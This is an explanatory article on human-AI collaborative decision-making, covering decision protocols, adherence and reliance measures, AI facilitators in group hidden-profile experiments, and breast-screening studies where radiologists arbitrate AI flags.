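# Human-machine collaborative decision-making: what happens when people do not follow the procedure

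## What does it mean to decide together with an AI system, and what is assumed about the people?

In human-machine collaborative decision-making, one or more people and a computer system both contribute to a decision. Today the system is usually an AI model that predicts, classifies or recommends. Hospitals use this approach to read scans, online platforms to moderate posts, and retailers to plan their stock. Research comes from computer science, economics and psychology, and much of it compares the performance of people alone, the system alone, and the two together.

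Breast screening can illustrate the parts of a joint decision between people and an AI system. The NHS in Britain invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Suppose an AI system replaces the second reader. A radiologist looks at the images and sees nothing wrong, but the AI system classes them as abnormal and draws a box around a spot in the left breast. The screening centre passes the case to another radiologist, who sees the images, the box and her colleague's opinion. She thinks the spot is probably harmless but is not certain. Whether the woman is recalled now depends on rules written beforehand and on whether the people involved follow them.

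### Protocols and arrangements

A protocol is the agreed procedure for a joint decision. It sets who sees what and in which order, who may overrule whom, and who decides. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) studied such protocols in medical diagnosis. They add that a protocol specifies what the AI system outputs (a single answer, a confidence score, a list or an explanation) and which users it is for.

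Written protocols can leave much unspecified. *Breast screening* (2024), the guidance for England's screening programme, requires double reading but lets each local service set its own arbitration policy. Arbitration is a further review by one or more experts to settle a case on which the first readers disagree. Some services use a third reader and others a small panel, and some also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall.

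The same software can be used in quite different protocols. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) distinguishes three in mammography alone: the AI system replaces one of the two radiologists, sorts the cases by risk, or marks the images while both radiologists read them. Across all fields, six arrangements matter most.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes advice before a human decision as by far the most common arrangement. A model supplies a diagnosis, a probability or a recommended action, and a person reads it and decides. Designers can show the advice from the start (an AI-first protocol) or hold it back until the person has recorded a tentative answer (human-first).

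Under selective automation the AI system decides some cases alone and people get the rest. Content moderation often works like this: a model catches the obviously prohibited posts and moderators judge the ambiguous ones. Computer scientists who train a system to do the sorting call the method learning to defer. Its ideal rule, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out before they modify it, is short. For a case with features x, hand the case to the person if

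P(the person is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

where the right-hand side is the probability of the likeliest answer y, given what the model can observe. If that answer has a probability of 80 per cent and a radiologist gets such cases right 85 per cent of the time, the radiologist should have the case. She can beat the model's best guess because she may know things that are not in x.

A model can also shorten the list of options instead of picking one. For example, it might show a dermatologist three of forty possible diagnoses, and the protocol may forbid her to choose any other. The shortened list is called a prediction set if its designers built it to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 95 times in 100.

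In the mammogram case, the AI system and the first radiologist read the mammogram independently, and a human arbitrator decides when they disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Without an arbitrator, a formula would have to combine the two opinions, which Nalisnick and colleagues treat as a separate workflow.

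A person and a model can also exchange opinions repeatedly, as in a conversation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which the model states a prediction, a doctor answers with hers, and they take turns revising until the two numbers are within a set distance of each other. The doctor may have noticed how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode as input for a model, and the exchange lets that knowledge influence the predictions.

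An AI system can also moderate a group and leave the choice to its members. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose among job candidates in a text chat. A language model that did not know the right candidate summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed early. Such a group aims for consensus, a decision that all its members accept. But when each member knows some facts that the others don't, and they talk mostly about the facts they share, they can all agree on the wrong candidate.

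Real use is often less orderly than any of the six. Someone who asks a chatbot a question between two meetings, for example, gets advice with hardly any protocol. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) describes eight dimensions along which arrangements vary, such as who controls whom and how far the person's information overlaps with the machine's, and it allows for unplanned dialogue alongside the structured protocols.

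### Terms for what people do with advice

Adherence means following an AI recommendation, and an override is a person's decision against it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the baseline policy is the one a person would follow without AI advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives a hospital's current standard of care as an example of a baseline policy. The adherence level is the share of the time that people follow the recommendation. In the paper's model, a doctor with an adherence level of 0.8 follows the recommended policy four times in five and her baseline policy otherwise.

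Counting how often a person's final answers match an AI system's can overstate how closely the person follows its advice. Suppose a radiologist's own answers match the system's on 90 of 100 mammograms, and she switches to the system's answer on four of the other ten. Her final answers match in 94 cases, but the advice changed only four of them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the system's, so this radiologist's reliance level is four out of ten, or 0.4.

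In experiments, over-reliance usually means accepting AI advice that turns out to be wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Suppose an AI system is right on 90 per cent of a certain kind of case, a radiologist is right on 60 per cent, and she cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong. She does best to follow it every time, but by this definition she over-relies in one case in ten. For this reason, Guo and colleagues object to judging over-reliance in hindsight. They would say that a person over-relies only if she sides with the AI system more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. Cabitza and colleagues define over-reliance as going with the machine against one's own judgement, so it can be "beneficial" when the machine is right.

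Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition with a loss L, a measure of error over a set of cases:

L(together) < min { L(person), L(AI) }.

If a radiologist errs on 12 cases in 100 and the AI system on 10, they achieve complementarity if they make 8 errors together, but not if they make 11, which improves on the radiologist but not on the AI system. Ferrario and colleagues warn that the measure requires the true answers, so nobody can compute it when the decision is made. They also warn that a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, and that two poor performers can satisfy the measure by doing slightly better together than either does alone.

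A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. The probability the predictor attaches to an answer must equal the average frequency of that answer within the case's group. If one screened woman in a hundred has cancer, a program that prints "1 per cent" for every mammogram is calibrated when all screened women form a single group, but it is useless for deciding whom to recall. Finer groups make the requirement stricter, and at the limit the predictor has to match the true probability for every case.

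### The compliance assumption

The compliance assumption is the often unstated premise that people will follow the protocol. It has two forms that are easy to confuse.

One assumption is that people follow the recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that most algorithmic recommendations come from an optimisation problem in which the recommended action and the action taken are the same. The designer works out the best plan assuming people will follow it in full. If they follow it only partly, the results can be worse than under the practice it was meant to improve.

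The other assumption is that people follow the procedure: they judge for themselves first, then look at the advice, report what they really think, and put in the effort the designer expected. Guo and colleagues are unusually open about this, listing as assumptions that the person makes her own prediction before she sees the AI recommendation and then consults the recommendation before deciding.

A person can satisfy the assumption that people follow recommendations while violating the assumption that they follow the procedure. For example, a human-first protocol might require a radiologist to enter her own opinion before the AI result appears. Because she knows that nearly all screening mammograms are normal, she could enter "no recall" for every woman without looking at the images, then wait for each result and adopt it. After 1,000 cases, the log would contain 1,000 first opinions and 1,000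 final decisions identical to the system's, so she would have followed every recommendation. If the system was wrong on 50 of those cases, she would be wrong on the same 50, and she would never have done the independent reading that should have caught some of those errors. A colleague who studies every image first and then overrides the system 30 times has followed the procedure but not every recommendation.

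When a protocol includes a person as a safeguard, perfect adherence is a reason to worry unless the advice is always right. What counts as adherence also varies between arrangements.

| Arrangement | Following the recommendation | Following the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before a decision | Adopting the AI system's answer | Weighing the answer against one's own reading of the case |
| Selective automation | Adopting any advice that comes with the delegated cases | Giving those cases full attention, even when they are all hard |
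| Restricted list | Choosing from the list | Examining the case before choosing, instead of taking the top entry |
| Independent reader with arbitration | Siding with the AI system at arbitration | Reading without knowledge of the other result where the protocol requires it; arbitrating on the images |
| Repeated exchange | Moving to the model's number | Stating an honest estimate each round and revising it for good reason |
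| Moderator of a group | Taking up its prompts; it recommends no answer of its own | Sharing what only oneself knows, and considering the alternative |

People can depart from a procedure without deciding to. For example, the English screening software has a "blind reading" option that hides the first reader's result from the second reader, but services need not switch it on, and *Breast screening* acknowledges that the second reader may learn the result from the paperwork anyway. In effort crowd-out, people gather or examine less information because the AI system has already given an answer. A radiologist, for instance, looks hard at the box the system has marked and less hard at the rest of the breast. Years of using AI support may also cause deskilling, a loss of unaided ability that weakens the baseline policy the designer was relying on.

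### Why designers assume it anyway

A decent reason to assume that people will follow the procedure is that a designer can then estimate how well people and AI will do together before anyone has tried it. Suppose an AI system would decide 70 per cent of cases alone, with 98 per cent accuracy, and people have so far been right in 85 per cent of cases like the remaining ones. The expected overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 94 per cent. All of those figures can come from records. However, the 85 per cent was recorded when the same people also saw the easy cases, and it may not hold once they see only hard ones.

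Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, observe that earlier work on this kind of sorting leaves out how people's beliefs and effort respond to the set of cases they receive. Mou and colleagues similarly criticize learning to defer, where most systems treat the expert's reliability as fixed although fatigue can change it within a working day. Agarwal and colleagues also note that there are far too many possible designs to test one by one, which limits the obvious alternative of testing designs on people.

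Breast-screening researchers can test an AI system on old mammograms without asking a radiologist to read anything new. For each mammogram, they can look up what the first and second readers decided, how any arbitration ended and whether the woman turned out to have cancer. They can then run the AI system over the images, substitute its answer for one reader's and compute the result. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) did this. Where the AI system and the first reader disagreed, the study used the historical arbitration decision if there was one. If there was none, it used the second reader's opinion, which in those cases was the same as the first reader's. The first reader's decision therefore always stood in disagreements without a historical arbitration, so a cancer that only the AI system had spotted in such a case could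 not lead to a recall in the simulation.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) filled the same gap with a simulated arbitrator, whose rates of catching cancers and of clearing healthy women approximated those of the original arbitrators. The AI system's reading can therefore prevail. But the paper still assumes that a radiologist arbitrating between an AI system and a colleague will be about as accurate as one arbitrating between two colleagues. Warren and colleagues object that such simulations cannot fully predict how human readers will respond, so they had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases.

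## Can an AI system help a group reach the right consensus?

When an AI system moderates a discussion and leaves the choice to the group, the protocol depends on members telling each other what only they know, and often they don't. Psychologists study this failure with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, a group has to choose one of several options. All members receive some facts in common, and each also receives a few that nobody else has. They can find the best option only by combining these facts.

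### Why groups miss what they collectively know

Córdova and colleagues gave groups of three a hidden profile task about a university job. Three applicants, A, B and C, have ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the right applicant is the one with the most exceptional ratings. All members see four of the attributes, and each member also sees two that the others cannot. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member can see.

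| Who sees what | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attributes only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First member (also sees mentorship and teaching) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member (also sees funding and interdisciplinarity) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member (also sees collaborations and research coverage) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before they talk, the first member prefers A, the second B and the third C. Suppose the third member mentions C's exceptional research coverage and nobody else reveals anything. The first member now counts three exceptional ratings each for A and C, and the second finds B and C tied. All three can reasonably accept C, even though A is better. They would have avoided this mistake if the first member had mentioned A's mentorship and teaching and the third had mentioned A's collaborations, because everyone would then have counted four exceptional ratings for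 A and at most three for anyone else.

Private facts are less likely to come up in discussion than public ones because fewer members can mention them. If each member of a group of three mentions any given fact they hold with a probability of 0.4, a public fact, which all three hold, comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. A private fact, which only one member holds, comes up with a probability of 40 per cent.

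*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) adds several psychological reasons. People prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like, some members say very little, and groups settle on an early favourite. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier findings that people discount facts that contradict their first preference, and find a fact more persuasive when somebody else confirms it, which nobody else in the group can do for a private fact.

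### Drafting a statement that everyone can endorse

In an earlier approach, an AI system writes the agreement itself. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through communication. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

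Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion. The program then holds an election with these predicted rankings and shows the winning draft to the group. Members write critiques, and the models repeat these steps to produce a revised statement.

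The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided after the process. The statements revised after the round of critiques gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

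These are measures of endorsement, and people can endorse a mistake. In the hiring example, suppose that three drafts each recommend one applicant, and that the members rank the drafts by the exceptional ratings they can see. The three members' rankings are A > C > B, B > C > A, and C > A > B. C beats both A and B by two votes to one. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can use to combine rankings, always elects an option that wins all its pairwise contests, so it elects C. A is the better applicant, but C wins even though each member's ranking was predicted perfectly and the count was fair.

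Members might reveal private facts when they write down their reasons, and the drafting model might then combine those facts. But the election selects drafts by how much members are predicted to approve of them, whether or not the drafts combine the facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design deliberately left aside the quality of the information behind people's opinions.

Aiming for consensus is easier to defend when a group is discussing the voting age than when it is making a diagnosis. The voting age has no correct answer to check against, and a statement that people with opposing views can accept is worth having. Some object to the goal even there. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy.

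When a question has a right answer, a measure of agreement can give a worse answer a higher score. *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) scores language models by how closely the text of the final proposal resembles the participants' initial positions. A hiring group that pools its facts and correctly chooses A could score worse than one that settles for a vague compromise, because two of the three members did not start with A.

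### A facilitator that does not know the answer

Córdova and colleagues tried to improve the discussion instead. Their program checks the group's chat every ten seconds. When it finds a new message, GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how helpful each would be at that moment:

- A summary scores higher when members are discussing several attributes at once, repeating themselves or asking what they have covered.
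- A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten lines, or has praised an applicant without naming an attribute.
- A devil's-advocate message, which makes the case for a rival applicant, scores higher when all three members agree quickly and nobody objects.

The scores fall if the group has recently received the same kind of message. If the highest score exceeds 70, the model writes the message in fewer than 75 words. If a member posts in the meantime, the program discards the message and starts again with the updated conversation.

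*Facilitating Automated Online Consensus Building through Parallel Thinking* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 16 groups in which a language model checked every 30 seconds whether to intervene. Participants gave it more mixed ratings than a simple facilitator that posted three messages per discussion, and the researchers attribute this partly to badly timed comments.

The facilitator in the hiring experiment did not know the ratings, but the prompt for the group-wide version listed which attributes each member held privately, such as funding for the second member. A real moderator would often lack this advantage.

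Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups of three to three conditions, with 46 groups in each. Groups had no facilitator, a separate facilitator privately messaging each member, or one facilitator messaging the whole group. The 414 participants were strangers recruited through an online platform. They talked for at least five minutes, then voted separately. Members received a bonus only if all three chose the right applicant.

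Without facilitation, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6 per cent) voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) with either kind of facilitation. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with facilitation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the true effect could be modest or very large.

The two versions seem to have worked differently. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings of A, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private messages had no clear effect on this average (1.9), but groups that received them repeated public facts about half as often, after adjusting for the amount of discussion. Both versions led to nearly 60 per cent more messages in which members agreed with a choice.

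### More agreement, right and wrong

More agreement is good only if people agree on the right applicant. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private messages, and 4.75 times as high with group-wide messages, as without facilitation. They do not report how many unanimous votes were wrong, but we can work this out. The odds are the number of unanimous groups divided by the number of split groups. With 46 groups per condition, the published odds ratios and confidence intervals fit 23 unanimous groups without facilitation, 37 with private messages and 38 with group-wide messages. For example, (38/8) ÷ (23/23) = 4.75. Subtracting the groups that chose A from these counts gives the middle column below.

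| Condition | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitation | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private messages | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Group-wide messages | 26 | 12 | 8 |

The number of wrong unanimous choices rose slightly, from 8 without facilitation to 11 or 12 with it, which could easily be chance. Unanimous votes were right about equally often in all three conditions (65 per cent without facilitation, 70 per cent with private messages and 68 per cent with group-wide messages). Facilitation mostly turned split groups into unanimous ones, and most of the additional unanimous groups were right.

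However, the remaining failures became harder to notice. Without facilitation, 31 groups failed to agree on A, and 23 of them visibly disagreed. With group-wide messages, 20 failed, but 12 of those were unanimous and would have looked like successes to an outsider. If an employer sent every split decision to a reviewer who is always right, it would make 8 wrong appointments out of 46 without the facilitator and 12 with it, but would need 8 reviews instead of 23. The difference between 8 and 12 may be noise in a sample this small. Still, anyone who relies on disagreement to trigger a review should check how many unanimous decisions are wrong after introducing a facilitator.

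Some groups also reached the right answer without having pooled the facts. Córdova and colleagues found that in 25 of the 52 facilitated groups that chose A, at most one member had seen or heard enough by the end to know that A had the most exceptional ratings. The first member starts with a reason to prefer A, so the other two may have followed someone who happened to be right. Across all conditions, all three members had enough information to identify A in 46 groups, but 14 of those groups still failed to choose it unanimously.

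In a larger experiment, Alsobay and colleagues found the same gap between hearing facts and using them, and facilitation did not improve decisions at all. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which posted every 90 seconds and had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of groups with a facilitator, compared with 39 per cent of groups without one.

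Yet only 23 per cent of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city. The figure was 31 per cent without a facilitator and 30 per cent with a human one, who was another participant rather than a professional. These differences could be due to chance. If the groups with the AI facilitator had decided by adding up the positive and negative facts they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen correctly. In 254 of the 281 groups, all five members reported the same decision, but at least 180 of those decisions were wrong.

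The most likely reason the results differ is that the groups began with different patterns of preference. In the city task, every member's facts initially favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring task, each member favoured a different applicant, so the group began in disagreement, with one member already favouring the right applicant. People who all share a first impression have less reason to re-examine it when a contrary fact appears. A committee whose members have all read the same misleading summary is more like the groups in the city task.

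Other differences could matter too. The hiring groups had an explicit scoring rule, while the city groups had to decide for themselves whether, for example, friendly residents outweigh high humidity. The hiring groups also had a newer model, a devil's advocate and a bonus for a correct answer. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

### Members who have a reason to keep quiet

A nudge can help someone who has not found the right moment to speak, but it may help less if that person expects to be penalized for disagreeing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed that the seniors' evaluation would determine part of the pay. The groups discussed whom to promote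 and which contractor to hire. Their instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bolder one.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In one version of the AI discussion, a language model posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other, the junior could also send the model an objection privately, which the model rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell which of the model's messages came from the junior.

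The secret channel, which was meant to protect juniors, lowered their psychological safety (how safe they felt to disagree) from 4.25 out of 7 without any AI to 3.17. Their rating of the overall experience also fell, from 3.79 to 2.92. With counterarguments alone, they rated the experience higher than without AI, at 4.92, and their psychological safety about the same, at 4.08.

Interviews suggest an explanation. One senior said of the AI's messages, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors then watched the group dismiss their argument and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. They also had to wait for up to eight messages before the model posted.

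These averages come from only about a dozen juniors per AI version, all playing a role for an afternoon. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether better-protected dissent leads to better decisions. The final choices matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, and juniors who liked the counterarguments did not necessarily gain influence. Anonymous relaying also has a drawback for a hidden profile, because a group that hears a new fact from an unnamed source cannot ask the person who knows it a follow-up question.

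Participants in the hiring experiment also preferred the shared facilitator to the private one, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. Some disliked that each member received different messages.

### When AI systems also give answers

A facilitator that gives no answer cannot mislead a group with a wrong one. Many systems do give answers, though, and people can now easily ask several at once. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how advice from several systems affects individuals. Its 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, then answered again. Each model was right 70 per cent of the time, and participants on their own were right 64 per cent of the time.

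In two of the three tasks, using three models helped more than using one. In the income task, final accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three models and 70.6 per cent with one. Using five models brought no further gain.

Participants were much more likely to follow the models when all three agreed. When participants were right and all three models were wrong, participants kept their answer in 21 per cent of cases for income, 32 per cent for dating and 42 per cent for reoffending. When one model disagreed with the two that were wrong, those figures rose to 60, 65 and 75 per cent. But adding a dissenting model doesn't automatically improve decisions, because dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. When participants were wrong about someone's income and most or all of the models were right, participants switched to the right answer in 90 per cent of cases if the models were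 unanimous and 46 per cent if they were divided.

Following a unanimous panel can be perfectly sensible. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, the chance that they are right when they all agree is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

If they always make the same errors, it is still only 0.70. The models in this experiment were decision trees taken from a single larger model and trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. Participants could not tell how much. The same problem arises when each member of a committee consults a different chatbot, since the chatbots may have been trained on much of the same text.

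Participants reported feeling very little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the models human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy or reliance. Most people who went along with the panel seem to have done so because they took agreement as evidence.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. These players had more knowledge of their own to defend than volunteers guessing a stranger's income. In teams of up to three, they agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers, which nobody could do in practice,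 would have given 77.6 per cent.

These teams were much harder to mislead. Overall, they gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7 per cent of cases. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, the figure rose above 10 per cent, still far below the rates among the Japanese volunteers. Expertise may explain only part of the difference, because a quiz player can be certain of an answer in a way that nobody can be certain about a stranger's income.

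The experts had more trouble when an AI teammate agreed with their mistake. Normally they rarely missed a correct AI answer when their own was wrong; Gor and colleagues put such misses at 3.9 per cent. But when one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time. Highly skilled teams were especially prone to this. An AI system that shares a group's error can therefore do harm by keeping the group from a correction it would otherwise have accepted.

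Quiz players also get feedback that other experts lack, because they see which AI teammates are right as the games go on. Teams improved with practice. When the two AI answers differed and one was right, they picked it 27 per cent of the time early in the tournament and 75 per cent later. A hiring committee may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and the doctors on a tumour board, who jointly decide how to treat cancer patients, may never find out what another treatment would have done.

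## What happens when AI joins a panel of medical experts?

Researchers can uncover many of the mistakes made in breast screening, whereas a tumour board may never learn whether it chose well. Some women get the all-clear but develop symptoms of cancer before their next appointment; doctors call these cases interval cancers. Others turn out to have cancer at the next screening round. Researchers can go back to the earlier mammograms, check whether an AI system flags them, and see how a panel of human experts responds to any warning.

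### How a mammogram reaches a panel

Screening programmes in the United States mostly use one reader per mammogram, and those elsewhere use two, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. When two readers disagree, an arbitrator or a panel decides, and may also review cases that both readers wanted to recall. Women the panel recalls have further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy.

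In Germany and Sweden, the panel is called a consensus meeting or consensus discussion. It mainly removes false alarms, since most women a reader flags do not have cancer.

If an AI system replaces one of the two readers, the programme needs half as many initial human readings. The panel then often has to choose between a colleague's opinion and the AI's result, and the AI can mark a suspicious spot but can't discuss it. If the AI system is added as a third reader, people do as many initial readings as before and the panel gets more cases.

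Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, measured this extra work among 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Two readers and a programme director then held a consensus meeting on every case that a radiologist or the software had flagged, and they could see the software's markings. The radiologists' flags led to 1,403 discussions and 689 recalls, and 105 of the recalled women had cancer. The software's flags led to 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls, which found 10 more cancers. That is about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer found.

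The software and the radiologists tended to miss different tumours. Nine of the ten cancers that only the software flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a type whose cells divide slowly. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four of the triple-negative type, which is often aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that a programme with one radiologist and the software would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, slightly more than two radiologists did. But this calculation reuses decisions from meetings that had all three readers' opinions, and nobody observed what the meetings would have decided with only two.

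### What British arbitrators did with the AI system's warnings

Warren and colleagues had real readers make the arbitration decisions. They ran an AI system from Google on mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 50,000 women at two London screening centres. The system could not process about 9 per cent of the cases, and after a few other exclusions 45,602 women remained. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

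The researchers compared two versions of the protocol. One combined the decisions of the two original human readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the AI system's. The two versions together produced the 8,732 cases for arbitration. The 22 readers worked in pairs at their own centres. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the previous opinions, which were notes and sketches from human readers and boxes the AI system drew on the image. They did not see how confident the system was.

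After arbitration, the two versions of the panel performed about equally. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the panel recalls, was 49.2 per cent with the AI system and 48.0 per cent with two human readers. These figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that the original screening had not found. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the panel does not recall, was 96.8 per cent with the AI system and 96.5 per cent with two human readers.

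The study set out to test whether the AI version was non-inferior, meaning at most 5 percentage points worse. This is a loose standard for specificity, because a 5-point drop would have meant recalling over 2,200 more healthy women. The results were much better than the standard required. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better.

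Replacing one reader with AI cut initial readings by 46 per cent, allowing for the mammograms that two people still had to read. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Warren and colleagues estimated net savings in reading time of 36 and 44 per cent at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. On the same assumption, their published counts give a saving of only about a third at each centre.

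Although the totals are similar, what reached the arbitrators differed greatly. The table shows how many women with cancer at least one reader flagged, then how many the arbitration process recalled. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Two human readers: flagged → recalled | Human reader and AI: flagged → recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
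| At the original screening | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Between screening rounds | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |

With the AI system, at least one reader flagged 124 women whose cancers doctors found only later, compared with 51 when both readers were human. But most of these chances for earlier detection were lost at arbitration, and only 31 of the 124 women and 21 of the 51 were recalled.

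Arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who had or later developed cancer: 13 with cancers found at the original screening, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. They also overruled 74 per cent of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124). The paper's sensitivity figures imply that the system flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the arbitrators overruled about 76 per cent of those flags (80 of about 105). They therefore rejected correct warnings about as often as false ones for cancers the original screening had not found.

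Some of those correct warnings were right only by luck. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI system had not marked the tumour, so an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious in the box had judged the box correctly. In 24, the system had marked only the tumour. In another 20, it had marked the tumour but also drawn boxes in the wrong places, and in the remaining four it had found one of several tumours.

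The arbitrators also had information that the AI system lacked. About 75 per cent of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram for comparison, compared with about half of all the women in AI arbitrations. A spot that has not changed in three years looks less worrying, and the arbitrators knew that the system ignored earlier images. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the system was unreliable in cases with earlier images. Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. Their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases with answers and a short pilot.

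Accepting every flag would not have been a good solution. If the arbitrators had accepted all 2,400 flags they overruled, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer, compared with four to one among the women the AI version did recall. To detect cancer earlier, arbitrators would need to pick out the right warnings. Warren and colleagues suggest this might be easier if the system compared earlier mammograms, drew fewer unnecessary boxes and displayed its confidence, but they have not tested these changes.

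### When the warning comes from a colleague

British arbitrators might have been just as sceptical of a human reader who flagged the same spots. A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, allows a closer comparison because two radiologists and an AI system independently read every mammogram. Any case that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. Karolinska Institutet (2023), the university behind the trial, reported that one radiologist and the AI system found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists.

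*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, sorted the 5,489 flagged cases among 54,991 women by who flagged them. The last column below shows the number of cancers divided by the number of discussions.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers per 100 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
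| AI system only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI system | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

The panel recalled women three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI system had. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. The panel seems to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag, which looks like under-reliance on the AI.

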